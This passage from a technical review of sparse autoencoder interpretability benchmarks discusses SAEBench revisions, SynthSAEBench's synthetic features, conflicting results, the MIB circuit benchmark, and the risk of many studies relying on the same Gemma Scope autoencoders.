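The sae-probes test was also added to SAEBench after the benchmark was published. "Evaluated on SAEBench" can therefore refer to different sets of tests, so a paper has to state which revision of the benchmark it used, as well as which revision of the SAE.

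### When the true features are known

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so a benchmark on real activations can't show directly whether an SAE has found them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoid this by making artificial activations from a known list of features:

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is the direction of one feature, each c is how strongly that feature is present (usually zero), and b is a fixed offset. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. The features are meant to resemble real concepts, so some are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and about two thirds belong to hierarchies. For example, a feature for golden retrievers could be active only when the feature for dogs is also active.

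Researchers train an SAE with 4,096 features on this data, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU. They then match its decoder directions to the true ones and check whether its features activate when the true ones do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct activations using only their first few features as well as all of them, recovered the true features best even though their reconstructions were poor. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed well without learning the true features, so explained variance alone is a bad guide to whether an SAE has learned them.

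Chanin also used the synthetic data to test the SAEBench metrics. He built a perfect SAE from the first 4,096 true features, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 ordinary trained SAEs. Sparse probing scores followed true quality fairly well but bunched together near the top, so they could hardly separate good SAEs from very good ones.

The benchmark assumes that features are directions that add up. SAEs are designed for this, but it may not hold in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore present the benchmark as a minimum test. An SAE that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to succeed in a real model, but one that passes may still fail there.

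Sharing a benchmark doesn't guarantee matching results either. When Korznikov and colleagues ran SynthSAEBench, TopK recovered the features best and Matryoshka worst, with similarities of 0.825 and 0.375 at 100 active features. This contradicts the ranking by the benchmark's creators, who put Matryoshka ahead of the other designs they tested but didn't include plain TopK. Both groups used the same data, but Korznikov and colleagues used their own training settings and a different measure of similarity. Their figures are also for 100 active features, about three times the true number, while the creators varied sparsity from 15 to 45.

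### MIB for circuits and causal variables

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) covers two other kinds of interpretability result, using four tasks and five models. One track is for circuits, and the other tests whether a method can find where a model stores causal variables, such as a digit it carries while adding two numbers.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition built on MIB, in which participants upload artifacts and the benchmark's own code evaluates them. In the circuit track, they submit either circuits of several sizes or an importance score for every component. The score is the area under a curve that shows how faithfully the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour at each size, so participants can't win by choosing one favourable size. For causal variables, they submit a location and a function that splits the activation there into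 features. The benchmark's code then changes the relevant feature and checks whether the model's answer changes as expected. This removes many of the problems in the AxBench dispute, because participants do not choose the judge or rewrite the test.

Distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn which directions in an activation hold a variable, was the best method for causal variables in the original results. SAE features did no better than unprocessed neurons. These results partly agree with AxBench, where methods that learn from examples of the target concept also tended to beat SAEs, which learn without them. Competition entrants later improved on the causal variable results with non-linear methods.

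### The risk of studying the same few autoencoders

AxBench, the reply to it and Chanin's audit all rely on Gemma 2 models and Gemma Scope. Nobody seems to have published a count of which models and SAEs recent interpretability papers use, so it is hard to tell how typical this is. But free, well-documented SAEs with labels and web pages are bound to attract researchers. If 20 papers study the same SAE, a fault in it can affect all 20, and their agreement can look like independent confirmation. For example, poor labels on Neuronpedia lowered SAE scores in AxBench, and Gemma Scope's single seed may have made features look more consistent across layers than they are.

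It is also hard to tell whether a result is due to the model or the SAE. When Jørgensen and Hansen applied their method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with SAEs from Llama Scope, they couldn't steer the model well. Llama may be harder to steer than Gemma, or the Llama Scope SAEs may be worse for this purpose. The SAEs were also trained on the base version of the model, not the Instruct version, which could be the whole explanation.

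Disagreements would be much harder to resolve without shared artifacts. If Jørgensen and Hansen had trained their own SAEs and used their own labels throughout, they could not have reproduced AxBench's low scores and then worked out what raised them. Chanin could measure the noise in a benchmark only because the SAE stayed the same. These are strong reasons to start from a shared SAE, but using one doesn't establish that a finding from it is true of the model.

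The remedy is to repeat the experiment with a change that depends on the claim. Retraining the SAE with a new seed tests whether a feature depends on the random starting weights. Training an SAE of a different design on the same activations tests whether the feature depends on the design. A difference of means for the same concept can be computed without an SAE, and if that direction also works, the model probably represents the concept in some form. Using another Gemma Scope SAE for the same layer is convenient but a weak test, because it shares its training data and seed with the original.

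In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs of five designs on two Gemma models and one Qwen model to test whether more interpretable SAEs are also better for steering. Most papers need far less than this. For the Llama result, it would help to run the same method on Goodfire's SAE, which was trained on the chat version. If steering then worked, the problem would be the Llama Scope SAEs or their use on the wrong version, not Llama itself.
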